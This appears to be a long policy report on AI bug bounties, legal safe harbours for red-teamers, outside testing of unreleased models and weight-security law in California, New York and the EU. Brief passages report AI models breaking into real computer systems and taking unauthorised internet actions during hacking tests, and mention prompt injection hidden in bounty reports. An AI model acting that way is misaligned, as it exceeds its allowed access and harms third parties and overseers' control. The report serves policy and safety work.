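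Some organisations have ended their bounties. The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program used in a huge number of products, had run one since 2019. It ended on 31 January 2026, as *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced. LWN reported that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had tried milder measures. When he asked people to declare their use of AI, they admitted it for three or four reports and then stopped. People he banned could open new accounts, and public shaming worked only to some degree.

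Google has far more staff than curl, but it also had to restrict its bug bounty. In October 2026, after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions, it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty for open-source software (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It had already complained in March about reports of imaginary or trivial bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). The pause should last until the end of the year, with an update in early 2027 (BriefTea, *Google paused bug bounty program until year-end due to overwhelming AI reports*).

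AI can take over some of the extra work. Participants at the CVE forum already used it to reproduce flaws and draft records, and a speaker from the bank Capital One said about 80 per cent of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no human changes. But others warned that models can misjudge reports without obvious signs of error, and that submitters can manipulate the models. For example, a report may contain hidden instructions for the model that reads it.

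A simple way to protect AI model bounties from reports of imaginary flaws is to make submitters prove their claims. A developer's software could run each submitted jailbreak 50 times in a closed test system and pass on only those that exceed a set success rate. This would remove most of the false reports without a person reading them, though someone would still have to judge whether the answers were dangerous. The biology bounties already have some protection because they accept only approved applicants. That keeps the number of reports manageable, but it also turns away unknown people who may have found a real flaw.

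## What legal protection and access do outside researchers get?

A researcher who reports a flaw through a bug bounty knows the rules in advance. But the bounties exclude most jailbreaks, and someone who looks for them without an invitation may break the company's terms of use and possibly the law. Many researchers therefore want a safe harbour, a promise by the company not to sue, report or ban people who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. A safe harbour usually covers only what the public can already use, so an outsider needs the developer's help to test an unreleased model.

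### What a good-faith tester risks

The most likely penalty for an outside researcher is losing their account. AI companies forbid users to seek harmful answers, but a tester has to ask for such answers to find out whether the safeguards work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had suspended people doing research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, after he or she found that its images plagiarised existing ones. It gave suspended users no refunds and blocked their credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open new accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) described such policies as an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws.

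A company could also sue a tester for breaking its terms, and two American laws might give it further grounds. One is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. It is unclear whether a jailbreak does either. Like any customer, the tester has an account and uses it to type text, but the terms forbid that kind of text. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the law in *Van Buren v. United States*, ruling that people who are allowed to access information don't exceed their authorisation merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. The ruling probably helps testers, although the case did not involve AI.

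Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures, such as the encryption on a film, that control access to copyrighted works. Software is also a copyrighted work, so researchers feared that a developer might claim its model's safeguards were such measures.

Some violations of both laws are crimes, and a company's promise not to sue can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. But that policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, as Ilona Cohen of the bug bounty platform HackerOne pointed out in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. For example, someone who tests whether a chatbot gives racist hiring advice is not looking for a security vulnerability.

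There is more evidence that researchers fear lawsuits than that AI developers bring them. The closest AI example Longpre and colleagues gave was OpenAI's claim, in its defense against a New York Times copyright suit, that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT. The fear still affects research. In informal discussions, fellow researchers described choosing milder topics or sharing findings only with close contacts. The discussions included only people who had gone ahead with their research, so they could not show how many others had given up.

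### The Copyright Office's ruling

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201. Researchers asked it to exempt tests of AI "trustworthiness", which look for problems such as bias and sexually explicit output. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that takes part in the process, supported an exemption modelled on the existing one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

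The Copyright Office denied the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, agreed that trustworthy AI was important but thought the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms, not from section 1201. She suggested that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help. Her colleague Suzy Wilson told reporters that the decision was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201" (IPWatchdog, *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

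The Copyright Office's reasoning helped researchers even though they lost. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Office concluded that three common techniques do not in themselves violate section 1201: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around limits on how fast a user can send requests. If a company threatens to sue a researcher under section 1201 for using one of these techniques, the researcher now has a good argument against the claim.

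The ruling does not change researchers' legal risk under the CFAA, and section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security. Even a full exemption would not have stopped companies from closing accounts, the penalty testers are most likely to face.

The U.S. Copyright Office has begun its next review. Petitions for new exemptions were due by 24 August 2026, and public comments close in March 2027, according to the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. The resulting exemptions should run from October 2027 to October 2030, so anyone who missed the August deadline will probably have to wait until 2030.

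### The proposal for two safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to solve most of the problem themselves by making two promises. One is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue good-faith researchers. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under the DMCA and waive any terms of use that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

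Under a technical safe harbour, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. If it suspended an account, it would give reasons, allow an appeal and restore the account if the research turned out to be legitimate. Both promises would cover research into any behaviour that the company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech and jailbreaks, as well as security vulnerabilities.

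Researchers would have to meet several conditions in return:

- They test only the systems that the company has opened to research.
- They report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days.
- They do not disrupt services, destroy data or harm other users.
- If they come across someone else's data, they stop, report it and delete their copies.

Protection depends heavily on who decides whether a researcher met these conditions. In 2024 both Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to judge good faith. Longpre and colleagues saw changing this as the most important condition of a legal safe harbour, and wanted researchers to be able to justify their conduct in court afterwards. A company that can withdraw protection whenever it likes has promised very little, and it will be most tempted to withdraw it when a finding is embarrassing.

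One proposal would let universities and non-profit organisations approve researchers for accounts in advance. Each organisation would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan had already played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. The proposal was also a response to concerns about favouritism, since researchers had the impression that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its programmes. Approval by outside organisations would reduce this, but a company could still choose only a few friendly partners, so the proposal also included independently reviewed appeals.

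### What companies have promised since

No major developer is known to have adopted the whole proposal. In 2024, after reading a draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", but it remained unclear exactly which activities these phrases covered. OpenAI also runs a network of outside testers chosen through an application process. It decides what they test, and some take part for as little as five to ten hours a year, CyberScoop reported in early 2026. The network gives its members clear permission to test but does not protect other researchers.

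Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow the rules of its security bounty. Its disclosure policy, as CyberScoop described it, allows only what is "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists. That limit suits software vulnerabilities better than jailbreaks, because measuring how reliably a jailbreak works can take dozens of attempts. Anthropic has separate programmes for universal jailbreaks in biology and for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Claude Fable 5, but neither covers research on political bias or self-harm.

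The other large developers seem to offer less for research on model behaviour, since most exclude jailbreaks from their programmes. A promise to protect everyone who follows a programme's rules is of little use to researchers whose work the rules exclude.

In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published the closest thing to an industry-wide safe harbour, a standard text that any of its customers can adopt. Adopters agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action against researchers, grant them limited exemptions from the terms of service and support them if a third party sues. The text applies only to systems that the adopter owns or controls. For example, a shop that builds its assistant on another company's model cannot authorise attacks on that model on the other company's servers.

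HackerOne largely agrees with the 2024 proposal on good faith. It advises companies not to be the sole judges of a researcher's good faith, and to turn to established best practice if they and the researcher disagree. Under its standard, companies also can't withdraw protection retroactively. The standard is weaker on account suspensions, because the guidance mentions neither appeals nor restoring suspended accounts.

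Companies also have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older safe harbour for ordinary software is on by default in new programmes. In its announcement, HackerOne named Anthropic as a customer but did not name any AI developer that had adopted the AI safe harbour. OpenAI uses a rival platform, Bugcrowd.

### Would a safe harbour also protect attackers?

A developer can object that broad immunity would also protect attackers, who would claim to be researchers once caught. The strength of this objection depends greatly on whether the immunity is from lawsuits or from account suspensions.

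A company's legal safe harbour gives little protection to people who misuse its model. Suppose a man gets a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, tells nobody and buys the ingredients. The safe harbour does not protect him, because he has not reported the flaw and has set out to harm people. The police can arrest him in any case, because the safe harbour covers only civil claims.

A cleverer attacker might report the jailbreak the same day and secretly keep the instructions. This attacker would seem to meet the conditions, but would give the company a name and a way to block the technique. The company would lose only the option to sue, and a lawsuit could not take back the instructions.

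The objection is much stronger against the technical safe harbour, because closing an account can stop misuse in progress. An attacker who kept an account open by claiming to do research could get the weeks of help that Anthropic thinks a biological weapons project would need. Advance approval by a university helps, but no university can screen perfectly, and someone may steal or share an access key like the one that let contractors reach Mythos Preview.

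Appeals after a suspension avoid most of the risk of sheltering attackers. The company can suspend a suspicious account immediately and restore it once an independent reviewer confirms that the owner is a researcher. An attacker can't use the account during the review, but a genuine researcher may lose days or weeks of work. For research into weapons and hacking, that loss is probably acceptable if the reviews are quick. For research into bias or copyright, a few more days of access could do little harm, so the company could leave the account open during the review. The risk of sheltering attackers is therefore a good reason to limit technical protection for the most dangerous subjects, but not to refuse legal protection.

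### Who tests unreleased models?

Safe harbours and public bounties mostly cover products already on the market. For unreleased models, developers choose a small number of outside testers. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) for the British defence institute RUSI, describes the main ones. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly pursue their own goals, METR measures how much substantial work a model can do by itself, and Irregular specialises in hacking. Governments also test models, and Britain's AISI assessed 30 between 2023 and 2025, though not all before release.

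These testers often get access that customers never do, which may include an unfinished version of the model or one with its safeguards reduced. Some tests compare people who have the model's help with people who don't, to measure how much it would help a criminal.

Outside researchers' freedom to publish depends on their contract with the developer. Hurel and colleagues recommend agreements that cover the disclosure of flaws, the protection of intellectual property and the destruction of data afterwards, and that require testers to tell the developer about any dangerous capability within a fixed number of hours. Some testers do publish unfavourable findings. For example, AISI reported in August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. A private tester may find it harder to publish such findings, because the developer decides whether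 to invite it back.

There is still no shared international standard for outside researchers' access. Hurel and colleagues found that companies decide on access case by case and that security requirements are inconsistent. European rules call for sufficient access for outside evaluators, but what "sufficient" means in practice is still disputed.

### What the tester learns and the developer exposes

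Outside testing can conflict with the promise to protect weights, because every tester is another possible route to theft. A tester has employees who may take bribes, laptops that hackers may break into, and logins that may stay active after a project ends. As written, the two 2023 pledges are compatible, since the companies promised to limit access to weights to people whose jobs require it, and some testers' jobs do. Whether the pledges conflict in practice depends largely on how deep the testers' access is.

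A public bounty for a released product adds little risk, because anyone can become a customer and send the same prompts. For deeper access, Hurel and colleagues use a three-level scale, AL1 to AL3, that other researchers proposed.

| Access | What the tester can do | What the tester can learn | What the developer exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black box | Send prompts and read the answers | Whether the model gives dangerous help and how well its safeguards hold | Answers that someone could use for distillation |
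| AL2, grey box | Also see the probabilities of possible words and the raw reasoning, and train the model further | What the model could do if someone removed its refusals | Clues to the model's design, and richer material for distillation |
| AL3, white box | Also inspect the weights, training data and internal documents | More about why the model behaves as it does, and whether the developer's own tests were sound | The weights and the knowledge needed to build a similar model |

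AL1 is the safest but can mislead testers. If a model refuses every request for help with a virus, the tester can't tell whether it is unable to help or was only trained to refuse. At AL2, the tester can train the model to stop refusing and then ask again. But AL2 also exposes information that attackers can use. The attack by Carlini and colleagues on OpenAI's models relied on the kind of word probabilities that AL2 provides.

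Hurel and colleagues also rated each kind of access by how much it would help an attacker. They rated the risk of model theft as medium for ordinary queries, because they counted distillation as theft, and high for reading a model's internals. They considered permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, because an attacker could remove safeguards or plant a hidden fault that affected every later user.

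The ratings rest largely on expert judgement. The Google-funded RUSI project consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and describes the ratings as indicative. They are more useful as a checklist than as measurements.

### An example: Meta's LLaMA

The Meta leak that RAND counted involved LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta let approved outside researchers download the model's weights. The full model soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues classify the case as accidental exposure because Meta did not intend to make the model public. But one of the recipients apparently passed it on, so the leak also resembles misuse by an insider.

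Because they had the weights, the researchers could inspect every part of the model and retrain it however they liked. Meta could not watch their experiments or cut them off. Longpre and colleagues note that Llama models are popular with safety researchers partly because testers don't need an account that could be closed.

Meta gave up control of every copy of the weights it shared with outside groups. If each group independently had a 2 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 per cent with ten groups (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and about 87 per cent with 100. An expiry date for access would not have helped much, because Meta could not delete files from other people's computers.

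Meta could have given the researchers nearly the same access to the model without giving them a copy of the weights. Hurel and colleagues recommend secure enclaves and environments from which nobody can export data. The researchers would have logged in to Meta's servers, run their experiments there and taken away only the results. A thief who stole one of their logins would still have had to get the weights past Meta's other controls. This arrangement is probably the best way to reconcile the two pledges.

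It would have made the researchers much less independent, because Meta could have seen what they were testing, decided which tools they could use and ended a project it disliked. They would therefore have needed protections like those in the technical safe harbour, such as a right to appeal to someone outside the company. Outside researchers depend more on a developer's promises when it guards its weights more closely.

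### When the test itself causes harm

Outside testing carries risks besides theft. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during an outside organisation's hacking tests. The models lacked their usual safeguards against hacking. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment left the connection open.

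No weights leaked, but the incidents showed that Anthropic had protected its own systems more carefully than its partners' tests. Since April, it had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It admitted that this work had not covered evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

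Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and resumed them under new conditions. Testers must now isolate the model from the internet by default and keep access keys outside the test environment. Before a test, they must let the model try to escape under close supervision. They must also check that the task is solvable, because a model that cannot finish a task legitimately may look for a target elsewhere. During the test, a monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes beyond what the instructions allow.

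These precautions are sensible, but a specialist firm can meet them more easily than a small university group, so they may reduce the number of outsiders who can test an unreleased model. Making the tests safer also requires Anthropic to trust testers with more information, because testers have to read a model's reasoning to monitor it, and could then use it for distillation.

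## Which of the promises are now law?

The companies that signed in 2023 intended their commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. Such regulations now partly cover weight protection. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to secure those models, and California requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to follow what they publish. New York will require much the same from 1 January 2027. None of the three requires developers to pay outsiders who report flaws, so the bounty pledge has not expired.

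### California

California's Senate Bill 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company secures unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

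That phrase covers insiders as well as hackers. But the legislators left out the specific measures in the 2023 pledge: limiting access by job, running a programme to detect insider threats, and keeping the weights in a secure environment. A developer has to describe its security and then match the description, but it doesn't have to meet a minimum standard.

A voluntary promise becomes enforceable once a company puts it in its framework, and the law also forbids materially misleading statements about whether the company is following it. But a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less. A company that promises to keep its weights safe from foreign intelligence services and falls slightly short has broken the law, even if its weights are much safer than those of a company that complies by promising only "industry-standard measures" and delivering them.

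A developer can also legally lower its standards. If it materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but nobody has to approve the change.

The duty to report a theft is narrow. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy agency copies a model and uses it for research, the developer does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident.

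Only the Attorney General can sue, and since January 2026 has been able to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. The Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly summaries of incidents starting in January 2027, so there are no official totals yet.

### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then rewrote it to match California's, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

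The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's thresholds and the same phrase about unreleased weights, but it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which makes a vague framework harder to defend. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, but as in California, the theft of weights counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

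An office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can make rules under it. To develop or operate a frontier model in New York, large developers must file a disclosure statement with this office and renew it at least every two years. The statement covers ownership and contact details, but not security.

A court or Congress could still override either state law. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

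### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a level of protection. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, and sets no minimum revenue for developers.

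"Adequate" is as vague as the 2023 wording, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) makes it more specific. The Code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers who sign must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers they intend to stop. The goal must cover insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any others the developer expects, and the developer must implement measures that meet it.

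The Code therefore fills the largest gap in the 2023 pledge, which didn't specify any attackers. Developers still choose their own goal, and a developer that doesn't expect a state to attack can leave states out. But developers have to explain to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable, and the Office can disagree.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model text based mainly on the Code, lists encrypting the weights, limiting unmonitored staff access, and guarding against insiders. It suggests that developers meet RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) before developing a model that can carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself. METR chose that level as an illustration and warns that such measures may not be enough.

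Signatories to the Code must protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them, so in Europe the duty continues after the model launches. The only exemption is for a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. It also means that the Code lets a developer stop protecting an ageing model once a more capable one with downloadable weights appears.

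Before or at launch, signatories give the AI Office an unredacted report on each model. It describes the Security Goal, the security measures, and how far they match outside guidance such as RAND's 2024 study of model weights. It also includes any available reports from independent security reviewers. The public has no right to see the full version. If someone steals the weights, signatories have five days to make a first report, even if no one has been harmed.

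The law is hardest to apply to a model that never leaves the company. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its main training run, so a developer that plans to sell a model in Europe has to protect it long before launch. But HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used only for research or testing before release. A developer could argue that the Act doesn't cover a model it never releases, even though that model may be the most valuable one to steal.

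The duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, though models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could therefore be fined up to $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million.

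Enforcement has begun with formal requests for information. The AI Office sent the first ones on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they went to leading developers and covered cybersecurity, among other things. In October the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), but legal experts dispute whether the Act applies to those incidents. None of these reports mentions a fine.

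The AI Office also has few people for the job. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
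| Duty on weights | Describe practices and follow them | Describe practices in detail and follow them | Adequate protection; signatories of the Code set a goal and meet it |
| Insiders | "Internal parties" | "Internal parties" | Signatories must include them in the goal |
| Deadline for reporting a theft | 15 days, only if someone dies or is hurt | 72 hours, only if someone dies or is hurt | Five days under the Code |
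| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Enforceable since | January 2026 | From January 2027 | August 2026 |

### Has the weights pledge expired?

The expiry clause is hard to apply because the companies did not specify whose regulations would count, how strict those regulations had to be, or whether each pledge would expire separately. A company could argue that California's law already covers the same issue, since the law mentions both unreleased weights and internal parties.

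The argument that law has replaced the pledge to protect weights is weak. The companies promised the White House that they would protect their weights, but California only requires them to describe their protections and follow them. The European rules are much closer to the promise and have arguably replaced it for models sold in Europe, but they are less certain to cover a model kept inside the company. Some signatories may also be too small to meet the American thresholds, or have no model that poses systemic risk under the European rules, so no law has replaced the pledge for them. In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each proposed a federal duty to secure weights, which suggests that they did not think existing American law was adequate.

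### Bounties, reporting channels and outside researchers

California does not require developers to offer bounties. When they release a model, they must publish a way for people to contact them, but an email address is enough, and they don't have to reply. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state, but a jailbreak that a researcher finds before anyone uses it usually doesn't count as one. New York's rules on both points are nearly identical, and neither state protects outside researchers from lawsuits or account bans.

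The EU Code goes further by suggesting bug bounties and anonymous reporting channels, though signatories can use other methods. HackerOne, which sells bounty services, had recommended bounties and said the final Code reflected many of its recommendations.

Signatories promise to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, including versions with few safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. They also promise not to retaliate, through legal action or technical means such as closing accounts, against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy. Companies may normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

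This is close to the two safe harbours that researchers proposed in 2024. But it protects only people whom the company has accepted as evaluators, which leaves out a stranger who finds a flaw while using an ordinary account. It also provides no rewards.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may be the first to learn that a company lacks the security it claims to have. California forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not to journalists.

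The new whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes an engineer who guards the weights. It excludes a salesperson who overhears something, though California's general whistleblower law may still protect that person. Because the new protection refers to employees, it may also exclude contractors, including many of the vendors' staff who work with unreleased models.

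A violation of the law is also an easier ground for a report than a danger to the public. If a company promises two-person approval in its framework and an engineer knows it has switched that off, the engineer can report a violation. If the company honestly describes weak security in its framework, it hasn't broken the law, so the engineer has to show reasonable cause to believe that the weakness endangers the public.

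Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. In court, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This high standard of proof matters because employers can nearly always name another reason for a dismissal.

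The New York State Legislature put no whistleblower rules in its Act. The EU's general whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has launched a tool for receiving their reports, as Mätzler notes.

### The federal proposals of 2026

OpenAI published its proposal for a federal law on 2 June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces it with comments for the Institute for Security and Technology. OpenAI wants companies to "implement cybersecurity and insider-threat protections to secure unreleased model weights". In one respect this is stronger than California's rule, because companies would have to protect the weights, not just describe their protections. But the proposal doesn't specify how strong the protections must be or which attackers they must stop.

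OpenAI also proposes requiring companies to report unauthorised access to sensitive weights, even if nobody has been injured, and to hire an outside auditor every year. In return, it wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that the override could take effect at once, while the federal standards and the auditors would take years to develop, which might leave developers accountable to nobody in the meantime.

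Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed plan eight days later. Developers would have to maintain a security programme, "scaled to the consequences of compromise", that withstands attacks by outsiders and insiders. It would cover the weights, the computers that train and run models, and the access of trusted partners. Developers would describe the programme to the public in general terms and give a federal agency the details on request. They would also have to hire or employ people to attack their defences regularly, including by posing as insiders, and tell the agency what kinds of weakness the attacks exposed and whether they had fixed them.

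Under Anthropic's proposal, any theft of weights would count as a critical safety incident and have to be reported within 15 days. Congress could override state law only by passing rules at least as strong as the proposal's, and only on the same narrow subjects. The proposal's list of offences that carry fines, though, includes failing to test a model, publish a framework or report an incident, but not failing to secure the weights.

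Both companies run bug bounties, but neither proposed requiring developers to run one. In the same period, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, which Khan notes includes incident reporting. By early December Congress had enacted none of these proposals, so no federal statute specifically required developers to protect model weights.

### Which kind of rule would work?

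*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, by RAND's Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compares security rules in seven American settings, then sets out and rates four options for AI.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Approval for sale to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
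| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements based on other industries and on interviews, since nobody has yet tried the first three on AI developers. They still help show which of RAND's four elements of compliance (institutions, requirements, verification and enforcement) the present laws lack. California has penalties, but each company writes its own requirements and in practice certifies its own compliance, since nobody routinely checks it. EU law provides for all four elements, but its weak point is probably a shortage of staff.

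Both middle options would add the missing check by having an independent assessor examine the company periodically. A company that fails can lose its approval or certificate. Khan objects that in OpenAI's version, the company chooses and pays its auditor, and the auditor checks only whether the company follows its own framework, so a weak framework would pass. There are also hardly any qualified auditors. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the audits themselves, perhaps sooner and more independently.

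The first option is close to licensing. A developer would register each high-risk model, assess its own security and submit a plan. Officials would assign the model to a risk tier, approve the plan, inspect the site and run their own attacks on the defences. They could suspend the operations of a company that failed. Mitch and colleagues considered this option the most likely to produce defences against states, but it needs a new law and a new federal institute.

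Government help with defence scores low as a policy by itself because it reaches only companies that want it. The help could include intelligence about attackers, tests by government hackers, and access to the government's system for vetting staff, none of which a company can easily supply for itself. An auditor can report that a developer has no protection against a foreign agent on its staff, but can't identify the agent. Licensing and help therefore work best together. A law might demand protection, such as SL5, that companies probably can't achieve without help, and careless companies could decline the help if no law required protection.

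### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Developers' first objection is that the cost of strict rules could slow research and keep small firms out of the market. The American thresholds address much of this concern by exempting any company with less than $500 million in revenue from the main duties. But a company that crosses the threshold takes on all of those duties at once. If full compliance cost $20 million a year, to use an invented figure, a company with $20 billion in revenue would pay 0.1 per cent of it, and one that had just crossed the threshold would pay 4 per cent. Khan compares such requirements to a tollbooth at the point where a start-up enters the frontier. Congress could phase the duties in, or base them on how dangerous a model is, as Mitch and colleagues recommend. If the duties depended on danger, a small company with a very dangerous model would still have to protect it, which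 is right, because the developer's low revenue would not deter a thief.

Secrecy is a more serious problem. Both states let developers black out passages for security reasons. Developers have to describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. But neither law requires routine checks on whether the cuts were justified. Khan suggests that developers file the full text confidentially with a regulator, as signatories of the EU Code already do.

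That solves the problem of hidden gaps, but a hacker who broke into the regulator might find every leading developer's defences described in one place. Officials could reduce this danger by reading the most sensitive documents at each company's offices instead of keeping copies. Anthropic's proposal to send the regulator only categories of weakness, with details on request, would also help.

The last objection is that companies would work to satisfy a checklist instead of improving security. For example, a rule that requires encryption of stored weights doesn't protect them in a server's memory, and a fixed list soon becomes outdated as attackers change their methods. The EU Code partly avoids this by letting developers replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose. But officials then have a harder time judging whether the replacement is good enough, especially with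 a small staff.

Regular attacks by professional testers are a better answer, because a company cannot pass them with paperwork alone. But if a team fails to reach the weights in three weeks, that shows little about whether a state could do it with three years and a bribed employee. A short list of compulsory basics, such as two-person approval and logs of all access to weights, would still be worth having alongside the tests. Those measures are cheap for a large developer, and an inspector can check them in a day.

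## Have the companies kept their promises?

Most of the companies have published too little for outsiders to tell whether they protect their unreleased weights as promised. The promise to reward outside reports is easier to check. By the end of 2024, half of the 16 White House signatories had publicly done something to keep it. The evidence on both promises has improved since then, but mainly for a few leading developers, and some of the most important evidence comes from anonymous sources.

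### What the companies had published by 2024

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 signatories against all eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking the wording from the White House text. Three indicators concern weights: whether a company has cybersecurity practices for them, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to the staff who need it. Two concern outside reports: whether the company has set up bounties, contests or prizes, and whether it includes its AI systems in an existing bug bounty.

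The researchers counted only documents that the companies themselves had released, not leaks or news reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish. They began with obvious sources, such as safety policies and technical reports. They then used a script to query the search tool Perplexity about what each company had done on each indicator, and read the pages it found. They stopped collecting documents on 31 December 2024.

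Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. A company got 1 point if its documents showed that it had met the indicator and 0 if they did not. They agreed on 363 combinations (75.6 per cent), and the whole team discussed the other 117. That agreement is only moderate, because about half of the final scores were 1, and two people assigning scores at random at that rate would have agreed about half the time. The researchers attributed many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments.

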